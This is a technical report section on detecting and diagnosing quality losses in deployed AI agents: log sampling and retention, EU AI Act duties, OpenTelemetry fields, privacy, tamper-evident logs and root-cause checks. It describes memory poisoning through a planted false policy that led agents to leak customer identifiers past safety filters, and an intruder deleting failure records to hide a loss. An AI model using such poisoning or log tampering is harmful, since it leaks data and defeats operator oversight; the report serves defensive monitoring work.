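
Keeping only a random 10% of outcome records, as monitoring systems often do with their data, would save about a third of a gigabyte a year, too little to justify the slower detection. The fixed test would still need 5,730 results to detect a one-point loss, and collecting them would take 57 days instead of six. A CUSUM limited to one false alarm a year would take about 41 days instead of eight, and about 410 additional tasks would fail in that time instead of 80. Its alarm would also be weaker evidence, because the alarm limit has to be lower with so few records a day.

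Keeping every failure but only a tenth of the successes distorts the success rate. The log would hold 100 failures and 90 successes a day, which gives a success rate of 47% instead of the true 90%. The operator can correct this by counting each stored success ten times, but anyone who analyses the log later has to know about the rule, and comparisons by source become less precise.

The tests don't use traces, so keeping only a sample of them doesn't delay an alarm, but it leaves staff with fewer examples to study afterwards. In the example with 2% of tasks exposed, about 118 exposed tasks fail in the two weeks before the overall average reveals the loss. A random 10% of traces would include about 12 of these failures, and the false document would have caused about nine of them. Those traces are often enough to see what the agent read and what it did next.

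A random sample spends most of its space on ordinary successes, though, so it makes sense to choose some traces deliberately:

- Every failed task, including those that customers complained about or staff corrected.
- A random 5% of successful tasks, as a comparison.
- Every task in which the agent wrote a note to its stored memory after reading outside material.
- Every probe task and every matched replay.

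Software that decides at the start of a task whether to keep its trace can't follow this list, because the task has no result yet. If outcomes take 30 days to arrive, the operator has to keep every trace for 30 days, which takes 15 GB at 0.5 MB each. After that, the operator can keep only the failures and the randomly chosen successes, which come to 145 traces a day. Keeping those for the rest of a year brings the total to about 40 GB, compared with 180 GB for everything. Traces of tasks that wrote to memory will add to this, depending on how often the agent writes to memory.

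When an alarm sounds, the operator should suspend all automatic deletion. Otherwise the traces from the beginning of the loss may disappear while staff are still looking for its cause.

### How long to keep them

The monitoring method determines how long the operator needs the records:

retention period = reference period + detection delay + outcome lag + time for investigation

In the running example, logs need to be kept for 174 days. A reference with a standard error of 0.1 points takes 90 days of tasks. CUSUM detects a one-point loss in eight days on average, but it can take longer, so the retention period allows 24 days, three times the average, which covers about 95% of cases or more. The outcome lag, which is the time until a result becomes known, adds 30 days, and the investigation adds another month.

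The table shows the same calculation for other agents, allowing 30 days for the lag and another 30 for the investigation in each case. The calculation for the agent with 20 tasks a day is based on a single fixed test with reference and current samples of equal size.

| Tasks a day | Loss size (points) | Reference period (days) | Detection (days) | Total retention period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 90 | 24 | 174 days |
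| 1,000 | 0.5 | 90 | 66 | 216 days |
| 20 | 5 | 27 | 27 | 114 days |
| 20 | 2 | 150 | 150 | 360 days |
| 20 | 1 | 580 | 580 | 3.3 years |

Keeping logs for six months is therefore just long enough to detect a one-point loss in an agent that completes 1,000 tasks a day, and much too short for one that completes 20. The slower agent completes about 3,600 tasks in that time, fewer than the 5,730 needed even with an exactly known reference. With such a reference, the smallest loss that 3,600 tasks can reliably reveal is about 1.3 points. If half of the tasks have to serve as the reference, it is about 2.6 points.

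An operator that can't keep individual records for years can save daily totals of tasks and failures for each task type, version and source before deleting the records. At 50 bytes per source per day, totals for 200 sources take less than 4 MB a year. They preserve the reference, so the operator can still see a slow decline. But the operator can't use them for checks it didn't plan for, such as whether one source caused trouble only with one version of the prompt. For a small agent, a daily total may describe a single customer, in which case monthly totals are safer.

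Staff can keep traces for less time, because they use them to study the loss and not to calculate the reference. In the running example, 84 days of traces (24 + 30 + 30) are enough, plus a few older ones for comparison.

### The log duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for *high-risk* systems, which include many used in hiring, credit or education, and some safety-related products. Most purchasing or research agents are probably not high-risk. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, which uses it. An agent's operator may be either or both.

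Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can set a different period in both cases.

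None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, according to Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation adopted in July and now in force, delayed the duty to keep logs. According to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 19*, that duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by Annex I, which concerns regulated products.

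Six months is the minimum, so a small operator may be able to justify keeping logs longer by showing how many tasks it needs to detect a loss. It is uncertain whether a regulator would accept this. Flux Point Studios, a software company that publishes a guide to the Act, takes a cautious view and recommends that operators log only what Article 12's three purposes require and replace names with codes where possible. Those purposes are to identify risks and major changes, to help providers monitor systems after sale, and to help deployers monitor them in use. Looking for a lasting loss fits the last two quite well.

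The Act is much less specific about what a log must contain. *Article 12, EU AI Act* sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. These fields are the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. A log could contain all of these without showing whether the result was right or which version of the model produced it. An operator can therefore meet the six-month rule and still be unable to detect a loss.

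### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common names and formats for monitoring data, so that programs from different companies can exchange it. Its basic record is a *span*, which describes one operation, such as a call to a model or a tool. The linked spans of one task form a *trace*.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define names for several fields of the outcome record: the agent's version, the conversation, the data source, the model requested and the model that responded. In the documentation's example, the request is for "gpt-4" and the response comes from "gpt-4-0613".

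The data-source field identifies a whole database, document collection or website. To find a single false document, the operator needs the list of retrieved documents, which is an optional field in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. Each entry should contain at least an identifier and a relevance score. Unless the operator adds a content hash, an altered document that keeps its identifier would look unchanged in the log.

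OpenTelemetry's fields for an agent call include the type of any error and the reason the model stopped, but not whether the answer was right. If a tool attributes one store's revenue to another without returning an error message, the error field will be empty. OpenTelemetry defines a separate event for evaluation results, but the operator has to supply the result and the date it became known.

The default settings matter more than the field names. OpenTelemetry advises software not to record instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user turns this on, because they are often large and sensitive. Recording tool results and retrieved documents is also optional. An operator who keeps the defaults and discovers a loss three months later will have times, model names and token counts, but no list of the documents the agent read.

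For production use, OpenTelemetry recommends storing large or sensitive content separately and putting a reference to it in the span. The upload function should run even for spans that the sampling rule drops, so that the operator can apply a separate sampling rule to the stored content. The documentation does not yet define a common format for these references.

All of these agent conventions have the status "Development", so they may still change. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. Existing programs should also keep using older versions by default, so two programs in one company may record the same fact under different names. If a field's name changes during the reference period, a comparison by source can break without any error. It is safer to copy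 the few necessary values into an outcome record whose format the operator controls.

### Privacy

An outcome record can be personal data even without any text from the conversation, because a customer code, a time and a list of documents about one illness may be enough to identify someone. The operator can lower the risk by storing the key to the customer codes elsewhere and limiting access to a few people. Traces need stricter limits because they contain what customers wrote. Such limits slow investigations, as Anthropic found in 2025 when it looked into complaints about its models' answers.

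Hashes can reveal information too. Although nobody can read a long document from its hash, someone who has the hash of a diagnosis can identify it by hashing a hundred likely diagnoses and checking which one matches. Yu and colleagues warn that hashes can also show that two customers stored the same content. They recommend separate stores for separate customers and, where such matches are sensitive, *salting*, which means adding an extra value to the text before hashing it.

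Adding a different random value to every record before hashing would make the hashes useless for monitoring, because the same document would get a different hash each time. Using one secret value per customer keeps that customer's records comparable. For public web pages and documents that all customers share, an ordinary hash is usually harmless and lets the operator compare outcomes across customers.

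Storing repeated content only once makes deletion harder. If a customer asks the operator to delete a document, removing the reference from that customer's records leaves the text in the store. Yu and colleagues point out that the operator also has to find and delete content that no record refers to any more.

### Logs that the agent or an intruder can alter

The records are useful only if whoever corrupts the inputs can't also change the records. If an agent does 1,000 tasks a day and the one-point loss raises its failures from 100 to 110, an intruder can hide the loss by deleting 11 failure records a day. That leaves 99 failures in 989 recorded tasks, which is still about 10%, so no test based on those records will detect the loss.

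The deletions are easy to notice if the operator also counts tasks somewhere else. For example, a billing system might show charges for 1,000 tasks when the log contains only 989, and the difference would recur every day. This check requires no statistics, but the agent must not have access to both systems.

Software other than the agent should write the log, because an agent's own account of its work may be wrong even without an intruder. A program between the agent and its tools, like the proxy in Tao and Yin's experiment, can record each source and calculate its hash before the agent sees the content. The result should come from the system that recorded it, such as the one that handles refunds. The agent may need to read old records to learn from them, but it doesn't need permission to change them. WikiTrace, for example, gives its agents read-only access to the stored runs.

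OpenTelemetry's upload function is weaker in this respect. It runs inside the program it monitors and may modify messages before storing them, so an intruder who controls that program could falsify the log as it is written. Immediately sending the records to a separate system limits the damage to tasks that run after the break-in.

To protect older records, the operator can link them in a *hash chain*, in which each entry's hash also covers the previous entry's hash:

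Hₙ = hash(record n, Hₙ₋₁).

If someone changes or deletes an old record, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. An intruder with full access could recalculate the whole chain, so the operator should copy the latest hash every day to somewhere the logging system can't write. Late results need their own entries, because adding them to an old record would break the chain. The chain adds about 32 bytes per entry, or about 23 MB a year with two entries per task.

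A hash chain shows only that nobody has changed a record since the software wrote it, so it does not protect against false feedback from customers.

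## Finding the cause after an alarm

An alarm means only that the agent has recently failed more often than the operator would expect from the reference. The reason may be chance, a change in how the operator measures outcomes, harder requests, a fault in the operator's or model provider's software, or a corrupted input. It makes sense to start with the checks that need only existing records or ordinary new tasks, because replays and removals take more work.

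| Check | Result that points to corrupted inputs | Result that points elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat the test on new tasks | The failure rate is still too high | The rate is back to normal, so the alarm was probably chance or the loss has ended |
| 2. Check the measurement and the task mix | The same judge finds worse results on the same kinds of request | The loss disappears after correcting for a new judge or a new mix |
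| 3. Compare versions | Old and new versions do equally badly | Only tasks that ran on a new version do worse |
| 4. Compare sources | Tasks that read one source, or one version of it, account for the loss | Tasks that read no outside material also fail more often |
| 5. Replay failed tasks | More of them succeed on clean inputs than on the saved live inputs | Both replays succeed equally often |
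| 6. Remove or restore sources one at a time | The loss stops without one source and returns with it | The loss continues whatever the operator removes |

Even if the last step gives a clear result, the operator still has to trace who changed the document to find out whether anybody planted the material.

### Confirming the alarm and dating the loss

The tasks that triggered an alarm can't also confirm it, because the alarm came when their failure count happened to be high. In the running example, the operator counts failures in another 5,730 tasks, which takes about six days, and treats more than 610 as confirmation.

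Suppose a real one-point loss occurs once every two years and a false alarm once a year, so one alarm in three is real. The probability that an alarm is real rises to about 89% if the new tasks confirm the loss and falls to about 10% if they don't.

The operator can estimate when the loss began and look for releases or changed documents near that date. With CUSUM, the simplest estimate is the last time the total was zero. Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, add a margin of error. Their method works with any monitor. It tests every possible starting date against the record and keeps the plausible ones. Its guarantee holds only if the loss began before the alarm. They prove that no method could give a stronger guarantee for a monitor such as CUSUM, which eventually raises a false alarm even when nothing is wrong.

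That method requires some knowledge of how outcomes are distributed under normal operation. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) gives a method that doesn't, but it assumes that the order of outcomes carries no information within the period before the change or the period after it. A weekly cycle in the outcomes would break that assumption.

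The start of a small loss is hard to date precisely. At 1,000 tasks a day, a standard approximation for long records gives a 95% range of about ten days either side of the best estimate for a one-point loss, and about half a day either side for a five-point loss. An operator who releases a new version every week will usually find two or three releases in the wider range, so the date alone rarely identifies the cause of a small loss.

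### Checking the measurement, the mix and the software

To check a model judge, the operator runs it again on saved answers from the reference period. If it rejects more of them than before, the judge has changed. To check the task mix, the operator weights the old success rate for each type of task by that type's current share. In the earlier example, where hard tasks grew from 20% to 30% of the total, this gives an expected success rate of 89%, so the change in mix accounts for the whole loss.

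Comparing versions includes comparing the software that passes the agent's commands to its tools, as well as the model. That software can also be at fault, and a log may not show it. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 47,828 commands from the everyday work of six developers at one company, who used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on Windows. Claude Code's Bash tool altered 12.0% of the commands that contained code, escape sequences or long text before they reached the program meant to run them. When the tool changed the backslashes in a command, the wrong action usually ran without an error message.

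Faulty software altered the model's commands and caused more than half of the failures, with no attacker or corrupted input involved. A method that judged the failures from the logs attributed 95.1% of them to the model. An operator who trusted the logs would have tried another model, whose commands would have passed through the same faulty software.

### Two investigations at Anthropic

Anthropic has published detailed accounts of how it traced two declines in its products' quality. Both were caused by the company's own changes rather than by an attack or corrupted inputs, but its engineers faced the same problem of finding a partial loss among many ordinary failures.

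| Change | Began | Fixed or reversed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 days |
| Wrong characters appeared in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 days |
| A compiler fault affected the choice of words | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another | 9 to 18 days |
| The model reasoned less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days |
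| The model lost its earlier reasoning after a pause | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days |
| A new prompt line limited the length of answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days |

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), users began to complain in early August, but their reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation. The company opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first bug appeared. That bug initially affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests over its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The engineers did not immediately connect the jump in complaints with that change.

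Anthropic gives no failure rates, so these estimates use the 32-point fall from the earlier LangGraph example. An operator watching the overall average would need about 85,000 tasks to detect the loss if 0.8% of tasks were affected, and about 240 if 16% were. Comparing results by server type would require far fewer tasks in the 0.8% case, provided the log recorded which server had answered.

With millions of users, Anthropic must have had enough traffic to detect the decline. It relied on benchmarks, spot checks and small trial releases, and its evaluations missed the decline partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, so they lacked the examples they needed to reproduce the bugs. The compiler fault also came and went with unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were running.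 A workaround had hidden it since December 2024, until engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), published on 23 April, describes a similar search. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but the complaints again looked like normal variation, and at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. The second change affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made the problem harder to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

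The third change had passed several weeks of internal tests. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt and measured each line's effect on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reversed the change. This method is the last check in the table, applied to a prompt instead of a document. Anthropic doesn't report how many evaluations it ran or how many tasks each contained. With enough evaluations, one will show a drop by chance, although the same drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation.

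InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes how one user, Stella Laurenzo, audited 6,852 session files and found that Claude Code had shifted from studying a problem first to editing files straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but the symptoms fit the causes Anthropic found. Saved traces can therefore reveal a change in how an agent works even when nobody has scored its results.

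### What overlapping causes do to an average

Suppose the three changes of 2026 had affected the agent in the running example on the same dates. This table uses invented losses of one point for the reduced reasoning, two for the lost reasoning and three for the prompt line.

| Period | Changes in force | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 25 March | Reduced reasoning | 89% |
| 26 March to 6 April | Reduced and lost reasoning | 87% |
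| 7 to 9 April | Lost reasoning | 88% |
| 10 to 15 April | None | 90% |
| 16 to 19 April | Prompt line | 87% |

The average success rate over the whole period is 88.4%, a rate the agent never had on any of these dates. The first repair, on 7 April, raises the success rate by one point. After three days at 1,000 tasks a day, this increase is only one and a half standard errors, so the operator could easily conclude that the repair had failed and undo it. The new fault on 16 April looks like the old one returning.

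The average is easier to interpret if the operator splits it by which tasks each change could affect. The lost reasoning, for example, should lower results only in sessions with a long pause. The operator can then test each repair on the relevant tasks, so a second fault elsewhere doesn't make the repair look ineffective.

One fault can also hide another completely. On one of the software paths that Yang and colleagues studied, 38 of the path's 69 failures appeared only after they had repaired the first faulty stage. A corrupted input can be hidden in a similar way if an agent misreads a product's name and so never reaches the false price. A repair that leaves part of the loss in place may still be correct, and the search should continue from there.

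### Replaying failed tasks

If comparing sources turns up a suspect source or is inconclusive, the next step is to rerun failed tasks on clean inputs. The result is easy to misread because many failed tasks succeed on a second attempt by chance.

A day with the one-point loss has 110 failures, of which 100 are ordinary and ten are additional. If the intraclass correlation is 0.6, which is within the ranges that Mustahsan and colleagues measured, about 36 of the ordinary failures will succeed on a retry, whatever the inputs. Nearly all of the ten additional failures should also succeed on clean inputs, for a total of about 46. An operator who credited the clean inputs with all 46 would overstate their effect more than fourfold. The only evidence against the live inputs is the difference between this total and the number of successes in a placebo replay on the saved live inputs.

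Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that someone reading a finished log can't tell what caused the failure from what only happened alongside it. They want researchers to restart the agent from a saved point with one thing changed, and to measure how well the restart reproduces the original run.

Their measurements show why the second part matters. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, then continued from a copy of each state with a fixed program in place of a model. The continuation differed from the original in nine cases when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 cases when 20% failed. Five copies of the same state always matched each other, so comparing copies would not have revealed the error. The saved data lacked the current position in the sequence of random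 numbers, and adding it removed every difference.

This matters less to an operator who compares only outcomes, because the final score was the same in all 24 cases. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found a similar pattern when they reran the saved code of 71 failed agent runs on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Only 42 runs matched the original in every printed output, database change and final verdict, but 66 matched in their database changes and verdicts, and 70 matched in their verdicts. Resetting the random numbers before each step raised the number of full matches from 42 to 68.

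Neither experiment asked a model to decide again, so they measure only how well an operator can restore the agent's environment. They don't measure how much the agent's own choices will vary. A live agent might read a changed login code or timestamp and act differently. The replay on saved live inputs covers both kinds of variation, which is another reason to include it.

### Blaming the model for a false memory

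An operator who skips these checks is likely to suspect the model. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes a company whose reports to the board begin to include customer numbers, which its rules forbid. Staff retrain the model, but the numbers come back. The cause is a document written like a compliance policy, which someone uploaded to the agents' shared memory three months earlier.

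One test of this scenario used three agents that gather data, analyse it and write a report. The agents' memory contained 90 ordinary documents and one false policy. In 59 of 65 valid cases, the main model's written reasoning cited the false policy as its authority. Two safety filters, one of them trained to recognise memory poisoning, raised no alarm at any stage.

Ahad and colleagues then applied three existing methods for diagnosing agent errors to 64 of these failures. One attributed all 64 to the model, another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory, and the third classified all 64 as ambiguous. The abstract's claim that the attribution system blamed the model in all 64 cases is true of only the first method. Ahad and colleagues also argue mathematically that nobody can distinguish a false memory from a faulty model by examining the model's behaviour alone. Their argument doesn't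 cover an operator who can remove the document and run the task again.

In that test, the program removed memory entries one at a time, starting with those the agents retrieved most often, and reran the task until the violation stopped. It found the false policy in 21 of 24 usable cases. In the other three, the model included patient identifiers even without the false policy. The program flagged no document in 14 harmless cases. These figures come from the last of six rounds, and Ahad and colleagues changed the procedure between rounds. In earlier rounds, the program found somewhat fewer of the causes or wrongly flagged one document, so an independent test might give worse results.

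In a longer test, Ahad and colleagues measured the share of outputs without a forbidden identifier only at the start and after five, ten and 20 sessions. The share had fallen to 19.3% of its starting level by the fifth session and stayed there. It may have fallen that far before the fifth session.

Outcome statistics can detect a collapse like this if the operator counts each violation as a failure. For an agent that normally fails 10% of its tasks, four failures in five tasks would occur by chance in about one of every 2,000 sets of five. If the operator relies on the same safety filters to decide what counts as a failure, the statistics will miss the collapse, because the filters passed the reports. Even when the statistics do detect it, the reports have already gone out, and a single leaked customer list may be unacceptable. Preventing such harm takes a control that acts before the agent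 does, such as a label that marks uploaded documents as untrusted.

The speed probably won't carry over to most live agents. The longer test used only the 14 false documents with the strongest effects, and their wording matched the searches the agents would make. A company's store may hold thousands of competing documents, and its requests vary more. The tests also used small open models with at most about 20 billion parameters. The measured harm depended heavily on the scoring method, since a search for the forbidden identifiers found them in 19.5% of outputs, while a method that included a model judge gave 87.7%. The misdiagnosis is the result most likely to carry over, because the logs in Yang and colleagues' study of real work also pointed to the model when the fault was elsewhere.

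### Removing and restoring sources

Removing one document at a time works well when the failure occurs in nearly every run, as in that experiment. For a small loss, the operator needs a live comparison that withholds the suspect document from a random half of the tasks. The agent's software still runs the search for those tasks, so the log shows which of them would have received the document. If the search returns the document in 2% of tasks and the document lowers their success rate by 32 percentage points, the comparison needs about 26 such tasks in each half, or about 2,600 tasks in all. Comparing the overall success rates of the two halves would take about 57,000 tasks.

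If two documents contain the same false price, removing only one does not stop the loss, because the agent still finds the other. The operator should then remove all the suspect documents, check that the loss stops, and restore them one at a time. But when a failure requires two faults together, fixing either one stops it, so each looks fully responsible.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) addresses the second problem by averaging each step's effect over many combinations of the other steps. In a simulated run that failed only if two steps both went wrong, the method gave those steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant third step almost nothing, close to the known answer. It also reruns each step unchanged many times and compares the share of bad outcomes, so that a single lucky run doesn't determine the result. Shah tested it only on artificial cases with known causes. When two steps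 must both go wrong, an operator usually needs to know only that repairing either one would stop the failures.

### What to do while the cause is unknown

The search can take weeks, and a one-point loss causes about 300 additional failures in 30 days. Waiting six days for confirmation is usually reasonable. A real loss adds about 57 failures in that time, so if only one alarm in three is real, waiting adds about 19 failures on average. At $20 per failure, an invented figure, those 19 failures cost $380. An operator whose precautions would cost more than that over six days does better to wait, unless a failure could do irreversible damage.

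Withholding a source protects customers if the source is false but deprives the agent of useful material if it isn't. With c for the additional failures per day without the source and h for the additional failures per day that a false source causes, withholding it is worthwhile when

probability that the source is false > c/h.

In the running example, 20 tasks a day read the suspect document, and if it is false, it causes about 6.4 additional failures among them. If withholding the document would cause two additional failures, the operator should withhold it once the probability that it is false exceeds about 31%. The operator can withhold a rarely needed web page on much weaker suspicion than the main price list would require.

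Restoring an earlier copy of the agent's memory removes false notes added since then without staff having to identify them, but it also removes everything useful the agent has learned in that time. The estimated start date of the loss helps staff choose which copy to restore. For a one-point loss, the 95% lower limit on the start date is about a week before the best estimate, so a copy from before that limit is safer than one from the day before the best estimate. Staff should still check the restored copy, because a false note can go unused for weeks before it does harm. They should also keep the current memory, because it may contain the evidence they need.

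Human review is best suited to tasks that combine a suspect source with a high-stakes action. Checking 20 tasks a day at five minutes each takes under two hours, while checking all 1,000 daily tasks would take more than ten full-time reviewers. Like a model judge, the reviewers need evidence from a separate source.

These measures can make the cause harder to find. If the operator restores the memory, withholds three websites and changes the prompt on the same day, and the loss then stops, nobody will know which step helped. Applying a measure to a random half of the tasks lets the operator compare results with and without it, but leaves the other half unprotected, which is hard to justify when the possible harm is severe. Sometimes the operator has to stop the damage before finding the cause. In 2025, Anthropic reversed its faulty change on Sonnet 4 even though it had been unable to reproduce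 the bug on that model.

After a repair, the operator should run the test again on new tasks, because the removed text may remain in a copy of the document or in the agent's notes. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ claimed that Claude Code's prompt still contained the instructions on length after Anthropic had announced their removal. InfoQ treats this as confirmed, but its only source is that user's report. Checking that the suspect text is gone takes minutes, while showing from outcomes that a one-point loss has ended takes another six days.

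### What the absence of an alarm means

Anthropic's prompt line passed weeks of tests without a visible drop, but a test can easily miss a drop this small. Suppose the 3% means three percentage points and the normal success rate is 90%. A comparison of 500 tasks with the old prompt and 500 with the new one would then have only about a 44% chance of detecting the drop. Finding no regression in such a test would be weak evidence that the prompt was harmless.

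The same applies to a monitor that has raised no alarm. The table shows the probability that the running example's CUSUM raises no alarm over a period when a loss is present from the first day. The CUSUM's limit is 5.3, which gives one false alarm a year.

| Loss size (points) | Chance of no alarm in 24 days | Chance of no alarm in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 20% |
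| 0.5 | 40% | 2% |
| 1 | 1% | Almost none |

After 24 days without an alarm, the operator can be fairly sure that the agent has not been losing a full point throughout that time, but a half-point loss remains quite possible. After 90 days, a half-point loss is also unlikely, but a loss of 0.3 points would still go unnoticed one time in five, and a loss of 0.1 points more than half the time.

The operator can therefore report "no loss of half a point or more over the last 90 days", but not "no corrupted inputs". The first statement depends on the reference being correct, tasks failing independently, and the measurement registering the failures in question. It is also weak evidence against a loss that began last week. An average can hide severe harm to a few customers. If only one task in 1,000 reads a false document, and all of those tasks fail as a result, the success rate falls by less than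 0.1 points.
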